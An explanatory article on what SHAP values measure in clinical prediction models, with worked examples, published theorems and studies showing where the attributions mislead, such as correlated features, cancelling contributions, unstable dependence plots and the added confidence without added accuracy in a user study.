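# Limits of SHAP for explaining clinical models and comparing feature importance across patient subgroups

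## What is a SHAP value, and how do clinical studies use it?

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is a family of methods and software that divides a statistical model's prediction among its inputs. In medicine the prediction is usually a risk, such as the risk of dying in hospital or of reaching kidney failure within four years. Each input receives a number in the units of the prediction. For example, a patient's age might account for two percentage points of risk and blood pressure for four. Researchers average these numbers over many patients to rank predictors. Some compute separate rankings for women and men, or for patients with and without diabetes, and compare them. Whether a difference between two rankings is evidence of a difference in physiology depends first on what the numbers measure.

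A clinical prediction model is a function that estimates an outcome from information about a patient, called features. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (Wright, Burk and colleagues, 2024) uses data on 270 patients to illustrate a model that predicts whether heart disease is present from 13 features, including age, type of chest pain and the result of a thallium stress test. An algorithm finds the function using data from past patients with known outcomes. Clinicians can then apply it to patients whose outcomes are still unknown.

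Some of these functions are short enough to read. A logistic regression without interaction terms has one coefficient for each yes/no or numerical feature, which shows which way the feature moves the estimate and how far. Boosting models are much harder to read because they add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) trained one on a US health survey of 14,407 people with 79 features to predict death over twenty years of follow-up. The resulting model had 6,765 trees, too many for anyone to learn how it treats blood pressure by reading them.

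Clinicians have practical reasons to want to know what a model's prediction relies on. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a deep-learning system for detecting pneumonia that relied on hospital-specific artefacts in chest X-rays instead of on the disease. They also give a simple example of a SHAP explanation. If the average risk is 10% and a patient's risk is 15%, SHAP might attribute +2 percentage points to age, +4 to blood pressure and −1 to current medications, which add up to the 5-point difference.

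### The Shapley formula

The arithmetic behind SHAP comes from game theory. In *A value for n-person games*, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley (1953) looked for a way to value taking part in a cooperative game, and derived a unique answer from three axioms.

*Practical guide to SHAP analysis* (Ponce-Bobadilla, Schmitt and colleagues, 2024) applies the problem to drug therapy. Given alone, drugs A, B and C produce a response in 40%, 50% and 60% of patients. A with B reaches 70%, A with C 65%, B with C 80%, and all three together 90%. To divide the 90% among the drugs, we average what each one adds over the six orders in which they can be combined. Drug A adds 40 points if it comes first, 20 after B, 5 after C, and 10 after both. It comes first in two orders, last in two, second after B in one, and second after C in one, so its average contribution is (40 + 40 + 20 + 5 + 10 + 10) / 6, or 20.83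 points. The same procedure gives B 33.33 points and C 35.83, and the three shares add up to 90.

A feature's Shapley value is this average over all orders. In general form, for a player *i* among a set *N* of *n* players:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

Here *S* runs over every group of players without *i*, including the empty group, and *v*(*S*) is what that group achieves. The difference on the right is what *i* adds by joining *S*. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings of the players in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

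Of all the ways to divide a total, only this formula satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the whole. Symmetry gives equal shares to two players who add the same amount to every group. The null-player axiom gives nothing to a player who never adds anything. Linearity says that when two games are added together, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of their shares in the two games. Shapley needed only three axioms. As Sobolev sets them out in *Shapley value*, the original efficiency axiom already covers the null player, because it requires any group that accounts for everything the game yields to receive all of it, which leaves nothing for outsiders.

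### From players to features

SHAP treats features as the players and one patient's prediction as the payoff. A drug can be left out of a regimen, but most prediction models need a value for every feature. Someone therefore has to choose a rule, called the value function, for what the model predicts when only some features are known. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, stress that the axioms hold for the game this rule creates, which doesn't mean they hold for the model. Two analysts can satisfy every axiom and still report different numbers for the same patient if they use different value functions.

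Ponce-Bobadilla and colleagues credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko with bringing Shapley values to machine learning in 2010. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the name SHAP and the popular software in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that six existing explanation methods shared one additive form, a constant plus one number per feature, and that within this form only Shapley values met all three of their requirements. The most substantive requirement is consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same regardless of the other inputs, the feature's attribution must not fall. Their value function is the expected prediction given the known features. Because this is hard to estimate, they also proposed an approximation that treats the features as independent.

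In practice the shortcut needs a background dataset, a collection of patients whose values stand in for whatever the analyst treats as unknown. The software keeps the known features at the values of the patient in question, copies the remaining ones from a background patient, runs the model on this hybrid record, and repeats the step for every background patient. The average of the results is *v*(*S*):

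$$v(S)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{b\in E} f(x_S,\,b_{\bar S})$$

where *f* is the model, *x* the patient, *E* the background dataset, and the barred *S* marks the features outside *S*. When no feature is known, this is simply the mean prediction over the background patients, and it serves as the baseline. When every feature is known, it is the patient's own prediction. Efficiency then yields the property on which all SHAP plots rest: the attributions sum to the patient's prediction minus the baseline. A different background gives a different baseline and, in general, different attributions.

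Marginal SHAP fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, as in the formula above. Conditional SHAP fills them in with values that are likely given the known ones. For example, if a patient is known to be tall, it uses body weights that are plausible for a tall person. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two methods agree when the features are independent and differ otherwise. Researchers still disagree about which one a clinical study should use.

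### A worked example

Suppose a model has two yes/no features, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. It predicts a risk of 0.05 for a patient with neither feature, 0.10 with feature 1 alone, 0.15 with feature 2 alone and 0.40 with both. In the background dataset, half the patients have feature 1, half have feature 2, and the two features are independent, so marginal and conditional SHAP give the same values.

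The baseline is the mean prediction over the four equally common kinds of patient, (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.175. For a patient with both features, knowing only feature 1 gives an expected prediction of (0.10 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.25, because half the stand-in patients lack feature 2 and half have it. If only feature 2 is known, the expected prediction is (0.15 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.275. If both are known, it is 0.40.

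The two features can be added in either order. Adding feature 1 first raises the expected prediction from 0.175 to 0.25, a gain of 0.075. Adding it second raises the expected prediction from 0.275 to 0.40, a gain of 0.125. Its attribution is the average of these gains, 0.10. Feature 2 adds 0.10 when it comes first and 0.15 when it comes second, so its attribution is 0.125. The two attributions sum to 0.225, the total increase from 0.175 to 0.40.

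Switching feature 1 on raises the predicted risk by 0.05 when feature 2 is absent and by 0.25 when it is present. The SHAP value of 0.10 for feature 1 is therefore not the effect of switching it on in any patient. It combines the two increases in proportions that depend on the background data, and it is relative to a baseline, the average prediction over those data.

The same steps for the other three kinds of patient give the following.

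| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Predicted risk | Attribution to feature 1 | Attribution to feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.40 | +0.100 | +0.125 |
| yes | no | 0.10 | +0.050 | −0.125 |
| no | yes | 0.15 | −0.100 | +0.075 |
| no | no | 0.05 | −0.050 | −0.075 |

The SHAP value for having feature 1 is +0.100 in one row and +0.050 in the next because the model combines the two features non-additively. Absent features also receive SHAP values. A patient without feature 2 has a lower predicted risk than the background average, and SHAP attributes the difference to that feature.

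### How software obtains the values

The number of subsets doubles with each added feature. The mortality model has 79 features and therefore 2<sup>79</sup> subsets, or about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup>, which is too many for any computer to evaluate one by one. Chen and colleagues count 24 algorithms that avoid evaluating every subset, and most clinical work uses only a handful of them.

For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give a direct answer: the attribution is the coefficient multiplied by the distance between the patient's value and the average value. For other models they introduced Kernel SHAP, which works with any model because it only needs to run it. Kernel SHAP switches features on and off in many combinations, records the expected prediction for each, and fits a weighted linear regression with one on/off indicator per feature. With *M* features, a combination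 that has *k* of them switched on receives the weight

$$\pi(k)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

and with these weights the regression coefficients are the Shapley values. The weighting favours combinations that are nearly empty or nearly full. With ten features, a combination of one or nine counts seventy times as much as a combination of five. Since the software normally tries only a sample of the combinations, the output is an estimate with some random error.

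Permutation SHAP follows the idea of averaging over orders more closely. According to the manual of the R function *permshap*, the algorithm starts from the patient's full record, switches the features off one at a time in a random order, and then switches them back on one at a time. Each pass yields two contributions per feature. According to the documentation of the Python package SHAP, the attributions always sum correctly, and a single pass is exact if the model contains no interactions beyond pairs of features. More complicated models need repeated passes with new orders.

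Tree SHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced for decision trees, random forests and boosting models, uses the structure of the trees. Linearity allows the program to treat each tree separately and add up the results, and a tree four splits deep tests at most four features on the way to any prediction. The computing time therefore grows polynomially instead of doubling with each feature, and the answer contains no sampling error. For their kidney-disease data, with 333 features recorded over 10,745 visits, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that general-purpose methods would need almost two days of processor time to produce low-variance attributions, and more than three years for attributions to pairs of features.

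"Exact" here means exact for a given value function, and Tree SHAP can use either of two. The default in the 2019 paper follows the paths of the trees and uses the number of training patients that went down each branch. Chen and colleagues class this as a somewhat biased approximation of conditional SHAP. The alternative computes marginal SHAP using a background dataset. If a paper reports only that it "used Tree SHAP", readers can't tell which of the two quantities it shows.

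### Plots, rankings and units

A waterfall plot explains one prediction. It starts at the baseline and adds one bar per feature, sorted by size, until it reaches the patient's predicted value. Padmanabhan and colleagues show one for a patient in a heart-disease dataset of 1,189 people from five hospital systems. The type of chest pain lowered the predicted probability by 0.15, and the slope of the ST segment on the electrocardiogram raised it by 0.14. All the features together brought the prediction 0.19 below the average.

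A beeswarm plot covers a whole cohort. Each row is a feature and each dot is a patient. The dot's horizontal position is the attribution, and its colour shows whether the patient's value for that feature is high or low. If the dots for older patients gather on the right of the age row, the model generally predicts higher risk for older patients. In the mortality model of Lundberg and colleagues, the rows for many laboratory tests had long tails to the right, meaning that an abnormal result raised the predicted risk a lot for a few people and had little effect for the rest.

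The bar plot reduces each row to one number, the feature's mean absolute SHAP value. This is the average size of the feature's attributions over a set of patients, ignoring their sign because positive and negative attributions tend to cancel. In the two-feature example they cancel completely, and both features average zero over the four kinds of patient. Their mean absolute values are 0.075 for feature 1 and 0.10 for feature 2, so feature 2 ranks first. Ponce-Bobadilla and colleagues give a clinical example, a boosting model that predicts blood pressure from age, sex, body mass index, drinking and physical activity. Age ranks first, with a mean absolute SHAP value of 5.86 mm Hg, followed by body mass index and then sex.

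When a clinical paper lists its "top predictors by SHAP", it has usually ranked them by this average. The average doesn't show direction, so it would still be 5.86 mm Hg if the model predicted lower pressure for older people. It also depends on how common a pattern is among the patients included, so a test that is decisive for one patient in two hundred can rank near the bottom of the bar plot. SHAP's *beeswarm plot* uses the same ordering by default. Its documentation warns that this ordering emphasises broad average impact over rare but large impacts, and offers the option of sorting by the largest single attribution. Ponce-Bobadilla and colleagues add that no general rule sets how large a value must be for a feature to count as important. They also advise computing SHAP values only for models that predict adequately, and normally on patients kept out of the training data.

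Attributions have the same units as the model's output, which for risks is usually either a probability or the log-odds. The log-odds is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and it is the scale on which logistic regression and most boosting models for yes/no outcomes add up their terms. On this scale, the baseline in the two-feature example is −1.82, the average of the four log-odds. That corresponds to a risk of 13.9%, compared with a baseline of 17.5% on the probability scale. The patient with both features then has attributions of 0.59 and 0.82, and feature 1's share of the total drops from 44% to 42%. This shift is small, but with more features their order can change too. An attribution of 0.59 on the log-odds scale does not mean 59 percentage points, and papers that use different scales report importance in different units.

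### How common SHAP is in clinical papers

*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of machine-learning models for adults with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sixty-four of them, or 85%, reported some method of explanation, most often SHAP. Boosting was the main type of model in 44 studies, and the reviewers think its compatibility with SHAP is part of the reason. Fewer studies reported checks on whether the model was sound. Thirty-eight reported calibration, which is whether predicted risks match observed frequencies, and 27 tested the model on patients from an independent source.

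Age, lactate, kidney function and the use of drugs to support blood pressure were among the features the sepsis studies highlighted most often. However, 69 of the 75 studies used versions of a single public database of intensive-care records, MIMIC. Many of the rankings therefore describe overlapping groups of patients, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies had used separate groups.

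Anaesthesia studies also favour SHAP, though less consistently. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) calls SHAP the dominant method of explanation in the field, with uses that range from predicting low blood pressure during surgery to predicting nausea after it. In one study it describes, which covered 5,406 patients, the main predictors of low blood pressure by SHAP included baseline blood pressure, age, sex, type of surgery and the drugs given to induce anaesthesia. Most models for postoperative delirium, however, came with no explanation. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the demand for explanations to regulators and journals, which increasingly expect some account of how a model reaches its output. They found no prospective trial in which predictions with explanations led to better patient outcomes than predictions alone.

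Most of this work explains models across the whole cohort. Mazza and colleagues found that the sepsis studies usually ranked features over all patients after the model was finished. Few studies tied the attributions to a treatment decision or a risk threshold for an individual patient.

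## What can SHAP say about one patient's prediction?

A clinician looking at a waterfall plot usually wants to know something practical, such as whether the predicted risk would fall if the patient's blood pressure came down, or whether it is safe to disregard a laboratory value whose bar has zero length. SHAP measures only how far this patient's prediction is from the average prediction over the background dataset, and how the Shapley formula divides that difference among the features. Whether the plot also answers the clinician's question depends mostly on the kind of model.

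### What the attributions guarantee

The efficiency axiom fixes the sum of the attributions for any model, but not how that sum is split among the features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that with conditional SHAP the split depends on which columns of the data count as features. Suppose the hospital's database in the two-feature example stores feature 2 twice, under two names, and the analyst includes both columns. The prediction stays the same for every real patient. But for the patient with both features, feature 1 now comes after at least one copy of feature 2 in two thirds of the orders instead of half, so its attribution rises from 0.10 to 0.108. Each copy of feature 2 receives 0.058, compared with 0.125 for the single column, so feature 1 now ranks first instead of feature 2.

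Marginal SHAP has a different weakness. It runs the model on records that could not exist. If a dataset contains height, weight and body mass index, the software will combine one patient's height and weight with another's body mass index. The model had no such records in its training data, but its output for them still affects the explanation. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two value functions a catch-22.

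Attributions are easiest to interpret for additive models, which are sums of separate functions, one for each feature. If *f<sub>j</sub>* is the function for feature *j*, marginal SHAP gives

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{b\in E} f_j(b_j)$$

where *E* is again the background dataset. No other feature enters the formula. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, point out what follows for additive models: a plot of a feature's attributions against its values matches exactly, up to a constant, how the prediction changes with that feature.

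A logistic regression without interaction terms is additive on the log-odds scale. Suppose its coefficient for age is 0.05 per year and the average age in the background dataset is 60. A 70-year-old then has a SHAP value of 0.5 for age, and a 50-year-old has −0.5. The difference of 1.0 equals the rise in log-odds over those twenty years.

Even with this simple model, one patient's attribution is easy to misread. A 60-year-old's attribution for age is zero because 60 is the average age, not because the model ignores age. Each further year still raises the log-odds by as much as it does for anyone else. The 50-year-old's attribution is negative, but getting older would still raise that patient's predicted risk.

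If the relationship between a feature and the prediction is curved, the feature can also have a positive attribution when raising it would lower the prediction. Suppose an additive model predicts a high risk of death for very thin and very heavy people and a lower risk in between. A patient with a body mass index of 17 will have a positive attribution for it, but gaining weight would lower the prediction. The attribution compares the patient with the background dataset. To learn what raising a feature would do, the clinician needs to compare the patient with a slightly altered version of the same patient.

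### Opposite models with the same attribution

For a linear model, an analyst can convert a feature's SHAP value into the effect of changing that feature by one unit, by dividing the SHAP value by the difference between the patient's value for the feature and the average. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that no such conversion is reliable for a sufficiently flexible class of models.

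Their theorem concerns one patient, one numerical feature and a window around the patient's value, such as a blood pressure within 10 mm Hg of 140. A user sees the attributions and has to choose between two descriptions of the model. In one, the prediction rises with blood pressure across the window, and in the other it falls. The user may apply any decision rule, including one that involves chance. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of choosing the second when that is true, each taken for the least favourable model that fits. The theorem states that

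$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A user who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. Using the attributions is therefore not guaranteed to be better than guessing.

The proof relies on two properties of SHAP, completeness (also called efficiency) and linearity. Linearity here means that in an additive model, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own function. The proof also assumes that some background patients have values outside the window, and that the class of models is rich enough to join any behaviour inside the window to straight-line pieces outside it. Many neural networks meet the second condition because they consist of linear pieces.

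The construction starts with a one-feature model. Completeness makes the feature's attribution equal to the patient's prediction minus the mean prediction over the background dataset. One can choose any behaviour for the model inside the window around the patient's value, then change the model outside it until the mean gives the desired attribution. In the following example, a third of the background patients have a blood pressure of 120, a third 140 and a third 160, and the patient's is 140.

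| Blood pressure (mm Hg) | Risk in model A | Risk in model B | Risk in model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 130 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 140 (the patient) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 150 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 160 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Baseline (mean at 120, 140 and 160) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| **Attribution for the patient** | **+0.05** | **+0.05** | **0** |

Models A and B give the patient the same prediction and the same attribution. Lowering the blood pressure to 130 would reduce the predicted risk to 0.15 in model A and raise it to 0.25 in model B. Models A and C are identical between 120 and 150, but their attributions differ because their predictions differ for patients at 160. Adding separate functions of the other features extends the construction to many features and, by linearity, leaves the attribution for blood pressure unchanged.

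This worst-case result rules out a guarantee that covers every model in a rich class, but it doesn't show that SHAP misleads about any particular trained model. The proof covers marginal SHAP and numerical features, but not yes/no features such as a diagnosis. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but did not prove one. Boosting models produce steps instead of slopes, but that offers little protection because each column of the table could also describe five steps.

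Odd models built for a proof might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. In a family of simple one-feature curves with one random coefficient, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the direction of the curve at the chosen point between 25% and 50% of the time.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five were tables covering wines, credit applications, chess positions, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone, and three contained images. For 20 test cases per network, they varied one numerical feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output. This showed whether raising the feature raised the output and whether the output responded strongly to it. They tried to predict both results from the attributions, using 40 different cut-offs.

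SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every comparison. Integrated Gradients, which is also complete and linear, did no better. Methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, such as its slope at that point, sometimes did much better on tabular data. No method beat random guessing by much on image data.

The experiment used no clinical datasets or boosting models, so its error rates may not carry over to hospital risk scores. Its test of direction also assumed that a high attribution means raising the feature would raise the output. The 50-year-old in the logistic regression shows why that assumption can fail even when the SHAP values are correct. Still, people do read attributions this way, and the experiment suggests that they will often be wrong.

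### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model to answer it. To learn how the predicted risk depends on this patient's blood pressure, for example, the analyst can vary the blood pressure, keep the other features fixed and compare the predictions. For the models in the table, two extra runs, at blood pressures of 130 and 150, would show that A and B respond in opposite directions.

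They also work out how many runs are enough to detect a response. Suppose we want to know whether the output moves by more than some amount *ε* when a feature changes by up to *δ*, and that *L* limits how steep the model can be. With *n* randomly chosen values, the test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

For a 1% change in output, a 5% change in the feature and *L* = 1, five runs have a 92% chance of detecting the response. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features require roughly 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%.

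A direct query that changes one value and holds the rest fixed can create an implausible patient, just as marginal SHAP can. It also shows only how the model's prediction changes, which may not match what would happen to the patient after treatment.

### Contributions that cancel

Bilodeau and colleagues argue that published clinical research has made the mistake of reading a Shapley value of zero as "no effect". Their example is a 2021 study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials by Liu and colleagues. The study used Shapley values to measure how much each criterion contributed to the hazard ratio for survival, which compares death rates between treatment groups. Liu and colleagues concluded that criteria with values near zero had no effect on the hazard ratio. Bilodeau and colleagues object that this inference may be no more reliable than guessing.

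Their theorem doesn't cover this case, because a trial criterion has only two settings, applied or dropped. But a criterion can still have a Shapley value of zero when dropping it would change the hazard ratio. Suppose the hazard ratio is 0.80 with neither of two criteria, 0.75 with criterion A alone, 0.70 with criterion B alone and 0.75 with both. Adding A first lowers the ratio by 0.05, and adding it after B raises the ratio by 0.05, so A's Shapley value is zero. Yet dropping A from a trial that uses both would lower the ratio from 0.75 to 0.70. Whether something like this happened in the cancer data depends on how the criteria interact, and recomputing the hazard ratio without the criterion would show whether it did.

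The same thing happens with features. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, give an example in which the three inputs and the output are each 0 or 1. If feature 1 is present, the output equals feature 2; otherwise it equals feature 3. A clinical model might similarly use one blood test for patients with diabetes and another for everyone else. All eight combinations of inputs are equally common, so the baseline is 0.5. For a patient with all three features, the output is 1.

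| Features already known | Expected output before adding feature 1 | Expected output after adding feature 1 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| feature 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 | +0.25 |
| feature 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| features 2 and 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The Shapley formula weights the two middle rows equally, so feature 1 gets a value of exactly zero. Yet feature 1 determines which test the model uses for every patient. If this patient's second test were negative, feature 1 alone would decide the output.

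*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) traces this cancellation to the value function. The expected prediction can rise or fall as more features become known, so some of a feature's contributions can be positive and others negative. If the value function is instead the share of variance that the features explain, no contribution can be negative, because knowing another feature never reduces that share.

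In this example, feature 2 receives 0.375 and feature 3 receives 0.125. The value for feature 3 is also strange, because this patient has feature 1 and so the output depends only on feature 2. The 0.125 comes from the orders in which SHAP adds feature 3 before feature 1. At that point, half of the stand-in patients lack feature 1, and feature 3 determines their output.

Amoukou and Brunel derive this effect for models that switch between two linear formulas. Suppose a model uses one formula for patients with diabetes and another for patients without it, and the features are independent. 40% of the background patients have diabetes, and a measurement adds 10 percentage points to the risk under the diabetes formula and nothing under the other. For a patient without diabetes who has the same measurement, SHAP credits the measurement with half of 40% of 10 points, or 2 points, even though that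 patient's formula doesn't use it. The credit is halved because the measurement comes before diabetes status in only half of the orders. Correlation between features can misplace credit in other ways, but this effect doesn't require it.

### Irrelevant features with the largest attribution

In another example, the feature ranked most important cannot change the patient's prediction by itself. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, describe a model with four yes/no features that outputs 1 only if feature 1 is absent and exactly one of the other three is present. Such a model could be an alarm that goes off only if a patient is not taking a certain drug and has exactly one of three warning signs. Suppose the patient isn't taking the drug and has no warning signs, so the alarm doesn't go off.

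The logic-based definition of relevance uses the smallest sets of features that guarantee the output when held at the patient's values, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to one of these sets. For this patient, the only such set is the three warning signs, all absent. Without a warning sign, the alarm stays off whether or not the patient takes the drug, so drug status is irrelevant. Each warning sign is relevant because adding any one of them would set off the alarm.

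The Shapley values rank them the other way round. Three of the sixteen combinations trigger the alarm, so the baseline is 3/16, or 0.1875, if all are equally common. Knowing that the patient isn't taking the drug doubles the expected output to 0.375, because only patients not taking it can trigger the alarm. Drug status adds 0.1875 if it is the first feature revealed, 0.25 if it is second or third, and nothing if it is last. Its attribution is the average over the four positions, 0.172. Each warning sign receives −0.120, so the irrelevant feature has the largest absolute attribution.

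Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one combination of inputs, and in 1.9% an irrelevant feature ranks first. If we count each combination of inputs separately, the rates fall to about 10% and 0.16%. Huang and Marques-Silva later proved, in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), that functions with these problems exist for any number of features above a small minimum. They didn't estimate how often trained clinical models behave this way.

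One can reply that logical relevance and average contribution are different. The null-player axiom gives zero only to a feature that adds nothing to any group of features, and drug status does add something because it determines whether a patient with one warning sign triggers the alarm. The attribution of 0.172 correctly reflects that people who don't take the drug trigger the alarm more often than average, but it isn't meant to identify what would change the output for one patient.

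This reply seems right as a defence of the mathematics, in that no axiom fails in the example. Marques-Silva and Huang's conclusion that Shapley values for explanation are "fundamentally flawed" is therefore too broad, and their later paper limits the claim to explanations in the form of rules. But the reply does not remove the practical problem. A clinician who used SHAP to find out what would have to be different for the alarm to go off would look first at the drug, which makes no difference for this patient. The example is more useful as a warning about the word "important", which covers both meanings, than as a refutation of Shapley values.

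### Stability and rising curves

Clinicians may hope to avoid these problems by looking at many patients instead of one, usually with a dependence plot, which shows a feature's attributions against its values for a whole group. Günther and colleagues use public data on heart disease to examine how a doctor might read such a plot to understand the model's prediction, rather than to learn about the disease. The patient is 43 years old and has an attribution of −0.22 for age, on the scale of the model's raw score.

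Similar patients don't always have similar attributions for age. In one boosting model the attributions were roughly similar, with most patients aged around 43 receiving between −0.3 and −0.1. But in a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, even people of nearly the same age among one patient's 50 nearest neighbours had attributions with opposite signs. Attributions add up to the prediction minus a constant, so they can only be stable where the prediction is stable, and a single waterfall plot doesn't show whether it is.

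In the boosting model, the attributions rise with age, from −0.22 for this patient to about zero at 53. This does not necessarily mean that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were ten years older, or that its predictions generally rise with age. Günther and colleagues tested this by changing only a patient's age in the same model. The prediction fell as age increased, even though the plot for that patient's neighbours sloped upwards.

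This happens because the plot shows only one term in the sum. When age changes, the attributions for other features can change too. Among this patient's neighbours with chest pain during exercise, for example, the attribution for that symptom ranged from 0.3 to 0.5, so it evidently depended on other features, possibly including age. If the attribution for age rises by 0.22 while the others together fall by 0.30, the prediction falls by 0.08. In an additive model, changing age doesn't affect the other attributions, so the change in age's attribution equals the change in the prediction. Günther and colleagues confirmed this with a boosting model whose trees had only one split each, which makes it additive.

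They propose attaching an "explanation card" to each SHAP explanation. The card shows the attributions of the 50 most similar patients and a curve fitted through them. The software also queries the model directly, varying the feature for each of these patients, and draws dotted lines around the largest and smallest changes in prediction. If the band between the lines is narrow, the doctor can read the curve as roughly how the model's prediction changes with the feature. If the band is wide, as it was for the patient whose prediction fell with age, the card includes a warning against reading the curve that way.

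A theorem gives this approach some support. Suppose that, within the group of similar patients, the variance left in each feature's attributions after accounting for that feature's value is at most *ε*. Then an additive model approximates the original within that group with a mean squared error of at most *d*<sup>2</sup>*ε*, where *d* is the number of features. The bound is loose, since *d*<sup>2</sup> is 169 with only 13 features. The dotted band is more useful in practice because it comes from the model's actual predictions. Günther and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether the cards help doctors misread explanations less often.

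### Decisions with and without SHAP displays

An imperfect explanation could still help people make better decisions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a controlled experiment. The 37 participants included professional fraud analysts but no physicians, so the results are only indirect evidence about clinical use. One of the five datasets concerned health risks in pregnancy, and the others covered credit, income and real financial transactions.

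Participants saw a case with the model's risk score, a bar chart of attributions and a short text explanation. They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear. The researchers compared eight versions of Shapley values, which differed in how they filled in unknown features, and used the same screen layout for all eight. Each participant worked under several conditions in random order, including one with no explanation. The experiment produced 3,735 case reviews, about 100 per person. The statistical analysis accounted for differences in dataset, model, case difficulty and participants' experience.

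None of the eight versions made decisions more accurate than giving no explanation, but the explanations consistently made participants more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see this as a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a computer's output. Doctors have other sources of information, including the patient, and might react differently. But feeling more certain after seeing a SHAP plot isn't evidence that the prediction is right.

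The experiment also casts doubt on the usual ways of scoring explanations without human subjects. An explanation scores higher if it concentrates on a few features, or if removing its top features changes the prediction more. These scores poorly predicted how clear participants found an explanation and how confident they were in their decisions.

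## What happens when clinical measurements are correlated?

Many entries in a patient's record contain overlapping information. Laboratories calculate estimated kidney function (eGFR) from blood creatinine, age and sex, so eGFR adds no information to a model that already has those three features. Mean arterial pressure is roughly one third of the systolic pressure plus two thirds of the diastolic. Other pairs, such as body mass index and waist circumference, rise and fall together because they reflect body size. Because clinical features are rarely independent, the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP usually changes the SHAP values.

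A 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 300 µmol/L has an eGFR of about 20, where 90 or more is normal. When creatinine is treated as known and eGFR as unknown, marginal SHAP fills in eGFR values from background patients, many of them normal. In those cases, the model predicts the risk of a man whose kidneys are failing according to his creatinine but healthy according to his eGFR. Conditional SHAP avoids this contradiction by filling in only values near 20. However, revealing creatinine then also reveals eGFR, so creatinine gets part of the credit for eGFR's effect on the prediction.

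### Credit for a feature the model ignores

In the simplest case, a model outputs the value of one test and does not use another, so *f* = *x*<sub>1</sub>. Both tests are standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The patient scores 1 on both, so the prediction is 1, and the baseline is 0.

| Known features | Expected prediction, marginal | Expected prediction, conditional |
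|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| *x*<sub>1</sub> | 1 | 1 |
| *x*<sub>2</sub> | 0 | 0.8 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. Marginal SHAP fills in *x*<sub>1</sub> from the whole background, where it averages 0. Conditional SHAP fills it in from patients with *x*<sub>2</sub> = 1, whose average *x*<sub>1</sub> is 0.8 if the two tests follow a joint normal distribution. Averaging over the two orders gives, for marginal SHAP,

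$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\,[(1-0)+(1-0)]=1,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\,[(0-0)+(1-1)]=0$$

and for conditional SHAP

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\,[(1-0)+(1-0.8)]=0.6,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\,[(0.8-0)+(1-1)]=0.4$$

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the general formula for a linear model with coefficients *β*<sub>1</sub> and *β*<sub>2</sub> and correlation *ρ*. The conditional attribution of the first feature is

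$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\frac{\rho}{2}\,(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2)$$

and swapping the subscripts gives the second. The first term is the marginal attribution. The second term moves credit between the features, and it grows with the correlation. If the correlation were 0.4, as it might be in another group of patients, the same model would give 0.8 and 0.2.

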